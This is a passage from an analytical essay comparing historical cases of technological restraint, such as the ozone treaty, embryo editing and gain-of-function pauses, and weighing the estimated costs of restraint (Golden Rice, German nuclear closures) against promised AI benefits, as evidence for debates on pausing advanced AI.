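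### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 originally required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Governments then tightened it repeatedly, eventually requiring industrialised countries to stop nearly all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries to do so by 2010. Rich countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch, and members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that had not joined. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls.

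The dispute over whether substitutes made the treaty possible or the treaty produced the substitutes matters less because the rules tightened in steps. Industry only had to be able to make the next cut, rather than replace CFCs in every use in 1987. Each cut created a market for substitutes, and better substitutes made the next cut easier to agree on. Where no good alternative existed yet, as with some asthma inhalers, governments could grant exemptions.

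Refrigeration and air conditioning remained available, and most users barely noticed the change. But many of the substitutes were HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

Smugglers sold illegal CFCs in the 1990s, and a larger violation came to light in 2018, when the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon after the discovery. Illegal production could be detected from abroad because the gas spreads across borders through the atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it. Several years of cheating delayed the recovery of the ozone layer only slightly, and scientists still expect it to return to its 1980 state over most of the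 world by about 2040.

### Heritable human genome editing

Heritable genome editing alters the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that later generations can inherit. By 2015, many countries had laws against using it to start a pregnancy, and China had guidelines against it. The organisers of an international summit in Washington that year said it would be irresponsible to proceed until safety questions were settled and there was broad social agreement.

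In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A third child was born the following year. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2021, China made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo. The organisers of an international summit in London in 2023 concluded that heritable editing remained unacceptable.

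Harris describes this restraint as coordination between the United States and China. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, notes instead that countries have barely pursued the technology despite never explicitly agreeing to hold back. Her description seems more accurate, since no treaty bans heritable editing worldwide. The restraint comes from national rules and from the disapproval of other scientists, which ended He Jiankui's career at his university and probably deterred others.

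This is less impressive as diplomacy, but it is encouraging that rival countries reached similar policies without having to trust each other. They may have done so because they weren't giving up much. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already have an unaffected child by screening embryos. Editing embryos to enhance intelligence or strength would be far more tempting, but nobody yet knows how to do it reliably.

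The restraint is also under pressure. In 2025, several American start-ups said they wanted to develop embryo editing. Meanwhile, treatments that edit a patient's own cells without affecting descendants have done well. In late 2023, regulators approved the first one based on the CRISPR editing tool, for sickle cell disease.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. The controversial kind makes dangerous viruses more transmissible or more harmful, in the hope of learning which natural strains could cause a pandemic. In October 2014, after several safety failures at US government laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for such work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause affected about twenty projects, and the NIH soon exempted some of them, including work meant to help develop MERS treatments.

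The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review. Only a handful of projects ever went through this review, perhaps because few were dangerous enough to qualify or because officials referred too few.

In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. It also told agencies to suspend funding for such research at home until a new policy was ready. The order replaced a Biden administration policy that was due to take effect the next day. It gave the White House science office 120 days to write the new policy. The office missed that deadline in September 2025, which left laboratories under a temporary rule with uncertain boundaries.

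Both pauses relied on federal funding, so neither directly stopped privately funded or foreign research. This gap had already caused a dispute in 2022, when Boston University researchers made a hybrid coronavirus. The NIH said they should have consulted it first, while the university said the researchers didn't need to because the government hadn't directly funded the experiments.

It's hard to say what the pauses achieved, because nobody can observe an accident that didn't happen. Their effect on useful research is also disputed, because virologists disagree about how much these experiments contribute to vaccines and surveillance. The case mostly shows that a government can stop funding research quickly but then has a lot of trouble defining which research it has stopped.

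### How common is restraint?

Suleyman's history is mostly about technologies that spread, but Grace and Matthijs Maas, a researcher in law and AI governance, have looked for technologies that didn't spread.

Grace lists valuable technologies that concerns about safety or ethics seem to have greatly slowed, including genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research. In one of her examples, US regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. She thinks people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces pushing them are weaker than most people assume.

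The examples in Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) are more often military. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Three countries abandoned radiological "death dust" weapons. States undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, most of which ended without a bomb. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so 71% to 76% of the programmes produced no lasting arsenal, though the count includes some that were only considered. Maas has since collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which he says need much more analysis.

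One objection is that the cases are hand-picked. A list of 160 restrained technologies implies a restraint rate of 32% if 500 tempting technologies were available, but only 0.3% if there were 50,000. Nobody knows the total, or even how to count it.

Some individual cases also look weaker on inspection. Maas includes a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, but historians have found that the shogunate only restricted guns and that many villagers kept them for hunting and protecting crops. He suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but electric cars also had heavy batteries and little range. He lists Project Westford, an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit for radio communications, as abandoned. The Americans launched the needles in 1963, and communications satellites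 then made the idea unnecessary.

Maas reasonably replies that selection also works in the other direction, because people forget the weapons that states didn't build. When a state abandons a promising technology, historians may conclude that it was never viable, even if officials at the time thought it was. Restraint may therefore be more common than it looks. But we can't tell how common, because we don't know how many successes have been forgotten, and many forgotten technologies were probably just bad ideas.

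AI Impacts uses a narrower test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where an actor might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that wouldn't directly affect that actor. This excludes projects that failed because they were expensive or useless. It's a better test for AI, but it depends on knowing people's motives, which are often unclear even to historians with access to the archives.

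Other attempts failed. The United States treated strong encryption software as a munition until 1996, but Phil Zimmermann's program PGP, released in 1991, spread abroad anyway. One case doesn't show that software is impossible to contain, but this one is closer to the problem of open-weight AI models than most of the successes are, because programs and model weights are both easy to copy across borders.

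The surveys refute the claim that people always build a valuable technology once they can, because a few good counterexamples are enough to disprove it. But those counterexamples don't show how likely restraint is to succeed in a new case.

### Were the restrained technologies as valuable as AI?

Few of the technologies that have been restrained promised profits close to what AI companies expect. CFCs, for example, brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so the company could give them up and sell substitutes.

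AI Impacts has made the best attempt to answer this objection, by studying geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. In its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa reports that cooling the planet could bring $1 trillion to $10 trillion in benefits a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Challenge trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, which would have saved many thousands of lives. People mostly held back from using these technologies, even though the benefits are large even compared with those of AI.

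As Korzekwa also notes, the main weakness of this evidence is that it's unclear who would have captured the value. A vaccine maker wouldn't have received most of the benefit of ending a pandemic a month early. Geoengineering is a stronger case, because a country that captured only 1% of the benefits would still gain $10 billion to $100 billion a year. But governments may be waiting to use it. Korzekwa isn't surprised that nobody has done so yet, since the costs of global warming are still fairly low.

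AI is different because its developers can sell it. When Korzekwa wrote in 2023, Microsoft had recently invested $10 billion in OpenAI, and investment in the industry has grown enormously since. I don't think any of the historical cases fully resolves the objection about commercial value. Nuclear weapons had comparable strategic value, but no company built a business on selling them to the public.

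The objection assumes that developers will keep seeing the technology as valuable to themselves. Grace points out that if superintelligence would probably destroy its creators, building it is worth less than nothing to them, and no deep economic force pushes people to build worthless machines. As with rival states, the danger restrains developers only if they believe in it. In the cases AI Impacts studied, memorable disasters seem to have changed many minds, and opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima. Regulators also had a personal reason for caution, because the public blames them for approvals that go wrong and rarely thanks them for those that go well.

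Strict rules can also hold back one industry without stopping progress elsewhere. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives the example of American nuclear power, and also argues that preventing innovation is much easier than preventing proliferation. Innovation needs capital, skilled people and the prospect of profit, whereas someone copying a technology can start from a design that already works. On this view, restraint is most likely to work before anyone has built the dangerous technology.

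### What an analogy can prove

Critics of the nuclear analogy say AI is too different for the comparison to be useful. AI is software, private companies lead its development, and governments disagree about its dangers in a way they didn't about the bomb after Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that an analogy can be useful without a close match. It can provide concepts such as deterrence, help people avoid repeating plans that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. If a policy that worked for uranium would fail for AI, learning why is also useful.

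She is right about all three uses, but none of them shows how likely an attempt is to succeed. The Baruch Plan shows that governments can seriously discuss international control of a technology and still fail to agree on it. Several of the works Hatz reviews acknowledge this limit. Ord notes that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, warn about drawing conclusions from a single case.

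### What the successes had in common

Comparing the six cases is a little safer than relying on one, but six is still a small number, and people remember these cases partly because they were dramatic.

| Case | Another way to get the benefit | Scarce input or gatekeeper | Can outsiders see violations? | Notable leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Alliances, for some states | Fissile material | Often | Four nuclear states outside the NPT |
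| Biological weapons | Other weapons | None comparable | Rarely | The Soviet programme |
| Recombinant DNA | Safer experiments | Research funders | Within a small field | Use of an uncertified material |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Substitutes | A few large producers | Yes, in the atmosphere | CFC-11 production after 2012 |
| Heritable genome editing | Embryo screening, for most couples | Fertility clinics | Sometimes, after a birth | Three children |
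| Gain-of-function research | Safer experiments, for some questions | Research funders | Rarely | Work outside federal funding |

Containment has succeeded most clearly where people could get much of what they wanted without the dangerous technology. Having an alternative helps, but it isn't enough. The Soviet Union built biological weapons even though it had thousands of nuclear weapons.

Containment seems to have worked less well for biological weapons than for CFCs or nuclear weapons largely because violations are harder to detect and the materials are easier to get. Scientists noticed the illegal CFC-11 within about six years without being told where to look. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological programme only when insiders defected. Nuclear inspectors have missed things too, but a state that wants a bomb must first get fissile material, so inspectors have something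 specific to look for.

The Asilomar rules and the Montreal Protocol also changed as people learned more, so nobody had to decide at the start how strict they should be forever. The NIH loosened its guidelines when the dangers looked smaller, while governments tightened the ozone treaty when the damage looked worse. Gain-of-function policy has changed repeatedly too, but more because one policy replaced another than because of steady learning.

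Other conditions matter less than one might expect. Recombinant DNA researchers held back without a law, and countries restrained embryo editing without a treaty. The NPT didn't need to treat countries equally. One country can go first when it doesn't value the technology much, as the United States did with biological weapons. Going first is harder with AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

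AI shares some of the conditions that helped contain earlier technologies. The chips used for training are scarce and physical, like fissile material, but unlike uranium, a trained model can be copied, as Sastry and colleagues observe in a study that Hatz reviews. Maas adds that unilateral restraint was easier when development was long and uncertain and yielded no profitable products along the way. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each version while they build the next.

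Humanity survived the leaks in all six cases. But AI Impacts raises the possibility that a single powerful AI system could threaten the whole world. If so, a regime as successful as the one for nuclear power would still not be good enough.

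## Counting the benefits and the cost of losing them

Controls strict enough to stop every leak would also take away more of a technology's benefits. Whether they are worth having depends on the size of that loss, but lists of benefits tend to mix very different kinds of evidence. The same list may include a fertiliser that feeds billions of people, a drug that seemed to help a few dozen patients, and a prediction that AI will end most disease.

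It helps to sort claimed benefits by how far each has got. A benefit is delivered if people outside the developer's organisation already use the technology and somebody can observe the result. It is in trial if researchers are still comparing people who get the technology with people who don't. It is promised if it rests on a forecast. Promised benefits may turn out to be the largest, but many will fail, so they should count for less. For all three kinds, the important figure is how much better off people are than they would have been with the next best alternative. This is harder to find than the number of users.

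### Delivered benefits

Synthetic nitrogen fertiliser is probably the largest benefit that any modern chemical process has delivered. Plants need nitrogen, but they can't use it in the form that makes up 78% of the air. In 1908, the German chemist Fritz Haber found a way to turn it into ammonia, which they can use, and Carl Bosch then made the process work on an industrial scale. Our World in Data's *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026) shows the share of humanity that depends on this process rising from 44% in 2000 to 48% in 2008. Its figures after 2008 keep the share at 48%, an assumption that fits a separate estimate that 3.8 billion people depended on the process in 2019.

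Nobody can measure this share directly, because researchers have to separate fertiliser's effect from those of irrigation, machinery and better crop varieties, and because rich countries turn much of their harvest into meat and biofuel. The estimates in Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) mostly fall between 40% and 50%. The alternatives to synthetic fertiliser were poor. Peas and beans add nitrogen to the soil, but in Western Europe in the late nineteenth century they typically yielded less than half as much as cereals. Manure was scarce, and there is more of it today largely because synthetic nitrogen grows the animals' feed. Without the process, the world would have far fewer people, though many of the missing people would never have been born, rather than having starved.

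Ammonia is also the starting point for most explosives. When the Allied blockade cut Germany off from Chilean saltpetre during the First World War, the Haber–Bosch process let Germany keep making munitions. Erisman (2008) links the process to 100–150 million deaths in armed conflicts. That figure is close to some estimates of all twentieth-century war deaths, and armies without the process would have kept fighting with whatever they had, so it works better as an upper limit on the extra deaths than as an estimate of them. Civilians can misuse nitrogen fertiliser too. According to Discover's *The Nitrogen Bomb*, the explosive in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing contained nitrate fertiliser from a feed store. The ammonium nitrate that blew up in Beirut in 2020 was the same compound that farmers spread on fields, as The Conversation's *Ammonium nitrate and iodine* points out.

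Hardly anyone would give up the process because of this. But a fertiliser bomb kills hundreds of people at most, and killing millions with explosives takes an army and an industrial economy. Fertiliser's good record is therefore weak evidence about a technology that might let one person kill millions.

DeepMind's AlphaFold, the best-known AI tool in biology, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Biologists use these shapes to work out what a protein does and how a drug might bind to it, but finding a shape by experiment can take months or years. Laboratories had determined roughly 200,000 structures in half a century. In 2022, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute published more than 200 million predicted structures for free. Two Google DeepMind scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and by late 2025 the company counted over three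 million AlphaFold users.

It's less clear what those users have achieved with it. Google DeepMind cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which found that scientists who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. That may be partly because productive laboratories adopt new tools sooner. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data in *Nature Methods* (2023) and concluded that the predictions are valuable hypotheses that speed up experiments but don't replace them. AlphaFold has helped biologists, but most of its possible benefits to patients are still in trials or only promised.

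AI weather forecasts reached ordinary people sooner. Many Indian farmers depend on the monsoon for water and can lose their seedlings if they sow just before a dry spell. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent text messages to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, predicting up to four weeks ahead when the rains would arrive locally. The forecasts combined Google's NeuralGCM, which mixes physics with machine learning, with an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and historical rainfall records. The monsoon began early that year and then stalled for about three weeks, a pause the forecasts had predicted.

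In the ministry's telephone surveys in two states, 31–52% of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions. The surveys had no comparison group, and farmers change their plans every year. An experiment by Fiona Burlig and colleagues provides better evidence. They studied 250 villages in the state of Telangana and offered monsoon forecasts to farmers in some of them, chosen at random. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land, while those who got good news spent more on their crops. The forecast didn't come from AI, but there is little reason to think farmers would respond differently to an equally accurate one that did. The 2025 messages therefore probably helped, though nobody has shown how much they increased the harvest.

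### Benefits in trial

Rentosertib is one of the clearest tests so far of whether AI can design a useful drug. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the disease but don't reverse it.

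Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) reported the phase 2a trial in *Nature Medicine*. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or to one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting what. The trial mainly tested safety. About 71% of the placebo group had at least one adverse event, compared with 72% to 83% of the groups on the drug, and some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest daily dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the 17 on placebo.

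The difference is about 119 millilitres, which would matter to patients if it were real and lasted. But the 95% confidence interval is 10.9 to 185.9 for the high-dose group and −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo group. Combining them gives a rough interval for the difference from just below zero to about 245. Picking the best of three doses also inflates the result. A trial this small can justify a larger one but can't show that the drug works.

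Other drugs have got further. In December 2025, the drug company Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had met its goals in two phase 3 trials, the large trials that normally come before approval. More than half of the patients taking it had at least a 90% improvement in their skin after 16 weeks. Its discoverers relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning, though people often call it AI-designed. A pill that acts on the same protein has been on sale since 2022, so the benefit to patients is only zasocitinib's improvement over that pill.

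But in May 2025, Recursion, another company that uses AI to find drugs, dropped its treatment for a disease of blood vessels in the brain after longer-term data did not confirm the early signs of benefit.

Jayatunga and colleagues looked at the wider record in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). Of 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 had succeeded, well above the usual rate of 40–65%. Only ten had completed phase 2, which usually provides the first good evidence of whether a drug works, and four of those had succeeded. That is about average for the industry, although with only ten drugs the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. These results suggest that AI is good at making molecules the body tolerates, but there is less evidence that it's good at choosing which part of a disease to target.

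In the decade to 2020, about 29% of drugs that entered phase 2 reached phase 3, 58% of those went on to seek approval, and 91% of those got it. Multiplying these rates gives a drug entering phase 2 about a 15% chance of approval. Anyone who counts the lives such a drug would save if approved should therefore divide by about seven, unless there is good reason to expect it to do better than most.

### Promised benefits

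The most influential forecast of AI's benefits is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working faster than a person. He predicts such AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". It might prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's and perhaps double the human lifespan. The five to ten years start once such AI exists, so his prediction can't be tested yet.

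Amodei argues that much of the progress in biology comes from a few discoveries, such as the CRISPR editing tool, that let scientists measure or change living things in new ways. He estimates that there is roughly one major discovery of this kind a year. Small groups of researchers often make these discoveries, sometimes years after they first became possible, and he takes this as a sign that talent is scarce. Millions of brilliant AI researchers might therefore make them ten times as often.

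He concedes several bottlenecks. Cells, animals and patients respond at their own speed. Scientists lack good data on many questions, some systems are too complex to predict, and laws and habits slow progress. No intelligence can break the laws of physics. But he argues that AI will find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by designing experiments that need fewer steps.

Suppose a new drug takes twelve years to develop, with five in the laboratory and seven in trials and review. If AI eliminated the laboratory stage, the drug would still take seven years, which is about 1.7 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require the whole process, including trials and review, to fit into about 14 months.

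Amodei could still be right, because he is predicting total progress, and companies can develop many drugs at once. If ten times as many good drugs entered trials each year, ten times as many would come out seven years later. But that would require far more trial patients and money, and most of the benefit would arrive near or after the end of his five-to-ten-year period.

Amodei thinks trials would also get shorter, because they are slow partly because they have to detect the small effects of mediocre drugs. COVID-19 vaccines went through trials in months, but that was partly because so many people were catching the disease. Pfizer's main trial enrolled about 43,000 people, and within four months 170 of them had caught COVID-19, nearly all in the placebo group. Alzheimer's develops over many years, so even a perfect way to prevent it would take years to test, unless regulators accepted an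 early sign, such as a blood test result, in place of the disease itself.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more general doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a technology takes effect only as fast as people and organisations adopt it, and that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Medicine has many examples. Malaria killed about 597,000 people in 2023, although drugs that cure it and nets that help prevent it have existed for decades. Amodei himself is less confident about how quickly poor countries would benefit than he is about the science.

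Suleyman makes similar promises. Writing for Microsoft AI, he predicts medical superintelligence within a few years, citing a diagnostic system his company has tested on published cases. He also predicts cheap, abundant renewable energy and storage before 2040. He points out that life expectancy has more than doubled in 250 years, and credits human intelligence and technology. That is a good reason to want technology in general, but it is much weaker evidence of what people would lose if a government restricted one kind of it. Much of the increase came from clean water, vaccines and better food, none of which required AI.

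### How to estimate what restraint has cost

People who oppose restrictions often point to the deaths that earlier restrictions caused. To estimate these, researchers have to imagine what would have happened without the restriction. They usually estimate how much harm the technology would have prevented each year and multiply by the number of years the restriction lasted.

Even when the harm is well measured, the other two numbers are partly guesses. The yearly reduction depends on whether the technology works outside a laboratory and how many people would have used it. The number of years depends on when it would have been ready and whether anything else was holding it back. Grace describes an American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines. Multiplying 500,000 deaths a year by three decades gives 15 million deaths, but researchers have been free to run trials since the 2000s and there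 is still no licensed vaccine. The ban may have led to many deaths, or it may only have delayed trials that would have failed anyway.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is the usual example of a life-saving technology that excessive caution kept from the poor. Scientists engineered it to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. A prototype existed in 1999, but environmental groups such as Greenpeace campaigned against it, and no country had approved it for cultivation by 2014.

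The best-known estimate of this loss comes from Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*. They start with the 2.3 million disability-adjusted life-years that India loses each year to vitamin A deficiency. This measure adds the years lost to early death to the years lived in ill health, weighted by its severity. In the pessimistic scenario they use, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 life-years a year, or 9%. They then add up all the future savings, discounted at 3% a year. The total would be 5.57 million life-years if the rice had arrived in 2002 and 4.14 million with a start in 2012. The difference is their headline figure of 1.4 million life-years, or 2.04 million without discounting.

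Wesseler and Zilberman describe these as life-years lost over the past decade, but their calculation delays the whole stream of benefits by ten years. New seed spreads gradually, so the benefits in the first few years would have been small, and part of the loss falls after 2012. If India reduces vitamin A deficiency in some other way in the meantime, that part of the loss will never happen.

The starting date is more disputed. Anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and rice researcher Dominic Glover call the claim that the rice was basically ready in 2002 "silly", according to Washington University in St. Louis' *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020). The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines had been trying since 2001 to breed the trait into local varieties. *Disembedding grain* (Stone and Glover, 2016) reports that more than 14 years later, the institute's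 best plants still yielded less than the same rice without the trait. On this account, farmers didn't have the rice mainly because breeders hadn't yet made a version worth growing.

In their reply, *Golden Rice*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) say they took the date from the expectations of experienced breeders and genetic engineers. They also argue that regulation caused some of the breeding trouble. Regulators approve each "event" (one insertion of the new genes at a particular place in the plant's DNA) separately. This makes it expensive to develop many in parallel, so breeders choose one and cross it into local varieties. With looser rules, they might have found a high-yielding plant sooner.

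That is plausible, since Stone and Glover agree that where the genes land can affect how the plant grows. But the institute was running field trials of nine events by 2008, so breeders had some choice. Nobody knows how much faster they would have been with more events to choose from. If regulation and opposition caused only five of the ten years of delay, the same method gives a loss of about 765,000 life-years instead of 1.4 million.

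It's also unclear how much good the rice would have done. Stone's team surveyed and interviewed more than 115 Filipino rice farmers and concluded that most commercial growers wouldn't plant it, while many families with deficient children have no rice land. The body needs fat to absorb vitamin A, and malnourished children eat little fat. A feeding trial seemed to show that the rice worked, but it gave children balanced meals with plenty of fat. The journal retracted the paper in 2015 because the researchers had breached ethical rules. The share of Filipino children with vitamin A deficiency fell from 40.1% in 2003 to 15.2% in 2008, after the country introduced supplements, nutrition education and fortified foods.

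Wesseler and Zilberman answer that they studied India because the deficiency there was likely to last longer, and that the alternatives cost more. They also assumed that the rice would remove only 9% of the burden, which allows for low uptake. Their figure is a reasonable estimate of what a ten-year delay would cost if a good variety were ready and farmers grew it. Those conditions may not have held, so the figure is much weaker evidence of what the rice's opponents cost India.

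More recently, the obstacle to growing the rice has been clearer. In 2021, the Philippines became the first country to approve it for commercial growing. In April 2024, the Court of Appeals in Manila revoked the permit after a challenge by 14 opponents, including Greenpeace. TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears* reports that the judges cited conflicting scientific views and barred commercial growing until government agencies prove that the rice is safe and meets all legal requirements. Food regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already assessed it favourably.

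The ban still seems to be in place. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*, from June 2026, mentions Supreme Court rulings that exposed flaws in the country's 2021 biosafety rules, but no new permit for Golden Rice. Officials nevertheless approved another genetically modified rice, enriched with iron and zinc, for growing. Courts and campaigners have clearly been responsible for the delay since 2024, though a year of delay now does less harm in the Philippines than it would have in 2003, because fewer children are deficient in vitamin A.

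### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is a better case for measuring the losses from restraint, because reactors have worked for decades and when a country closes one, other power stations have to replace its output immediately.

Kharecha and Hansen, two climate scientists then at NASA and Columbia University, estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that coal and gas would otherwise have generated the electricity that reactors produced, and multiplied that electricity by the deaths each fuel causes per terawatt-hour (roughly what 300,000 European homes use in a year). The death rates came from a 2007 paper in *The Lancet* by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson, who put European coal at about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour and nuclear at less than 0.1. Their range for coal runs from 6 to 98, so the estimate of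 deaths prevented could be about four times too high or too low. Even the low end of that estimate is far above any mainstream estimate of deaths from nuclear accidents.

That figure measures what nuclear power delivered. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated the cost of giving it up in Germany, which shut eight of its 17 reactors within months of the Fukushima accident in 2011. They used hourly data on power stations to train a machine learning model to predict how much each station would have generated if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, then estimated the extra pollution and the deaths it would cause. In a 2019 version of the study, they estimated that the phase-out led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year. In the published version, they put the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly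 because of deaths from air pollution.

At 1,100 a year, deaths would total 11,000 in ten years. A group of UN agencies and governments estimated in 2005 that Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation, though estimates that include the rest of Europe are several times higher. If the lower figure is right, the closures would have had to prevent more than two Chernobyls a decade to save lives overall.

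This is stronger evidence than exists for Golden Rice, because the reactors were already running and the data show what replaced them. But the deaths were inferred from studies of how pollution affects health, not observed directly. The study also compares Germany with a hypothetical Germany that kept its reactors and built just as much wind and solar power. German politicians had agreed on an earlier phase-out in the same years that they passed generous support for renewables, and many voters saw the two as one project. If that support depended partly on the promise to close reactors, the comparison overstates the harm from closing them. The number of deaths per year has probably also fallen, since Germany now burns much less coal than in the years the study covers.

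Estimates are less reliable when they cover a longer period. Peter Lang (2017) estimated that the world could have avoided up to 9.5 million deaths by 2015 if reactor costs had kept falling, and construction had kept accelerating, as in the industry's early years. But few technologies keep their early rate of growth for forty years, and costs may have risen for reasons besides safety rules and public opposition, such as slower growth in electricity demand and the difficulty of managing very large projects. Lang's figure indicates how much might have been at stake, but the German study comes closer to measuring the harm from one decision.

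AI has no equivalent of the German study yet, because nobody has taken a widely used AI system away from a country and measured the effects. People who say that slowing AI would lead to a certain number of deaths are, like Lang, projecting how benefits would grow. Their projections may be less reliable than Lang's, because most of AI's benefits have not begun.

### Do stagnant societies collapse?

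If Suleyman is right that stagnant societies tend to collapse, abstaining from new technology would do far more harm than any of these estimates suggest. Suleyman and Bhaskar write of coming technology that "without its fruits we are exposed and precarious". As evidence, they cite in their twelfth chapter a survey of sixty civilisations that lasted about 400 years on average, and they argue that without new technology civilisations reach hard limits in energy, food and social complexity.

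An average lifespan can't support that argument, because it doesn't distinguish societies that stopped inventing from those that didn't. A survey by the science writer Michael Shermer, published in *Scientific American* in 2002, even points slightly the other way. His sixty civilisations lasted 421 years on average, but the 28 that arose after the fall of Rome averaged only 305, although they had better technology. These figures aren't good evidence that technology shortens a civilisation's life either, because Shermer included modern states that haven't ended, which lowers the later average, and counted each Chinese dynasty separately, although China outlived all of them.

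Individual cases are no clearer. The western half of the Roman Empire fell in the fifth century, while the eastern half, which had much the same technology, lasted almost a thousand years longer. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns had over 250 years of internal peace with fairly slow technical change. The regime fell soon after American warships arrived in 1853 and forced it to open its ports. That suggests falling behind well-armed rivals is dangerous, which is a reason for a country not to give up a technology alone, but it doesn't show that countries would collapse if they all gave it up together.

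Where stagnation and collapse do occur together, either could have caused the other. Collapse can cause stagnation because people fighting a civil war or fleeing a famine don't invent much.

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter also supports the idea in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, with more officials, specialists and soldiers, and that each addition takes more resources and achieves less. Eventually people may be better off letting the structure collapse. New technology or a new source of energy can delay this, but Tainter thinks innovation can't reliably prevent it because research has diminishing returns too.

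Suleyman and Bhaskar are more convincing about the present. Modern societies have problems that get worse if nobody invents anything. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, for example, and a large international study forecast in 2024 that resistant infections would directly kill 39 million people between 2025 and 2050. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that a world that stopped progressing might get stuck for a long time with the ability to build terrible weapons and no good defence against them.

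These are good reasons not to stop all progress. But a world that held back only the most advanced AI would presumably keep progressing at about the rate of the late twentieth century, when nobody had such AI and few people would have called their society stagnant.

But such progress might not last. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. So far, the world has kept up by training more researchers, but the UN expects the population to peak in the 2080s, so the number of researchers may eventually stop growing. AI systems that do research could then be the only way to keep progress going. This is a serious argument against giving up advanced AI forever, but a much weaker one against a pause of five or ten years, because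 any shortage of researchers would develop over many decades.

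## Separating the benefits from the danger

People would lose much less by giving up the most advanced AI if a safer kind could provide most of the same benefits. The same is true of any technology whose benefits and dangers come from different parts of it. The difficulty is finding a way to separate those parts.

### Joy and Kurzweil

In April 2000, Wired magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) warned about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms). He pointed out that a bomb explodes only once, but an engineered organism or a microscopic robot might copy itself. Small groups might also be able to make such things without rare materials or large facilities.

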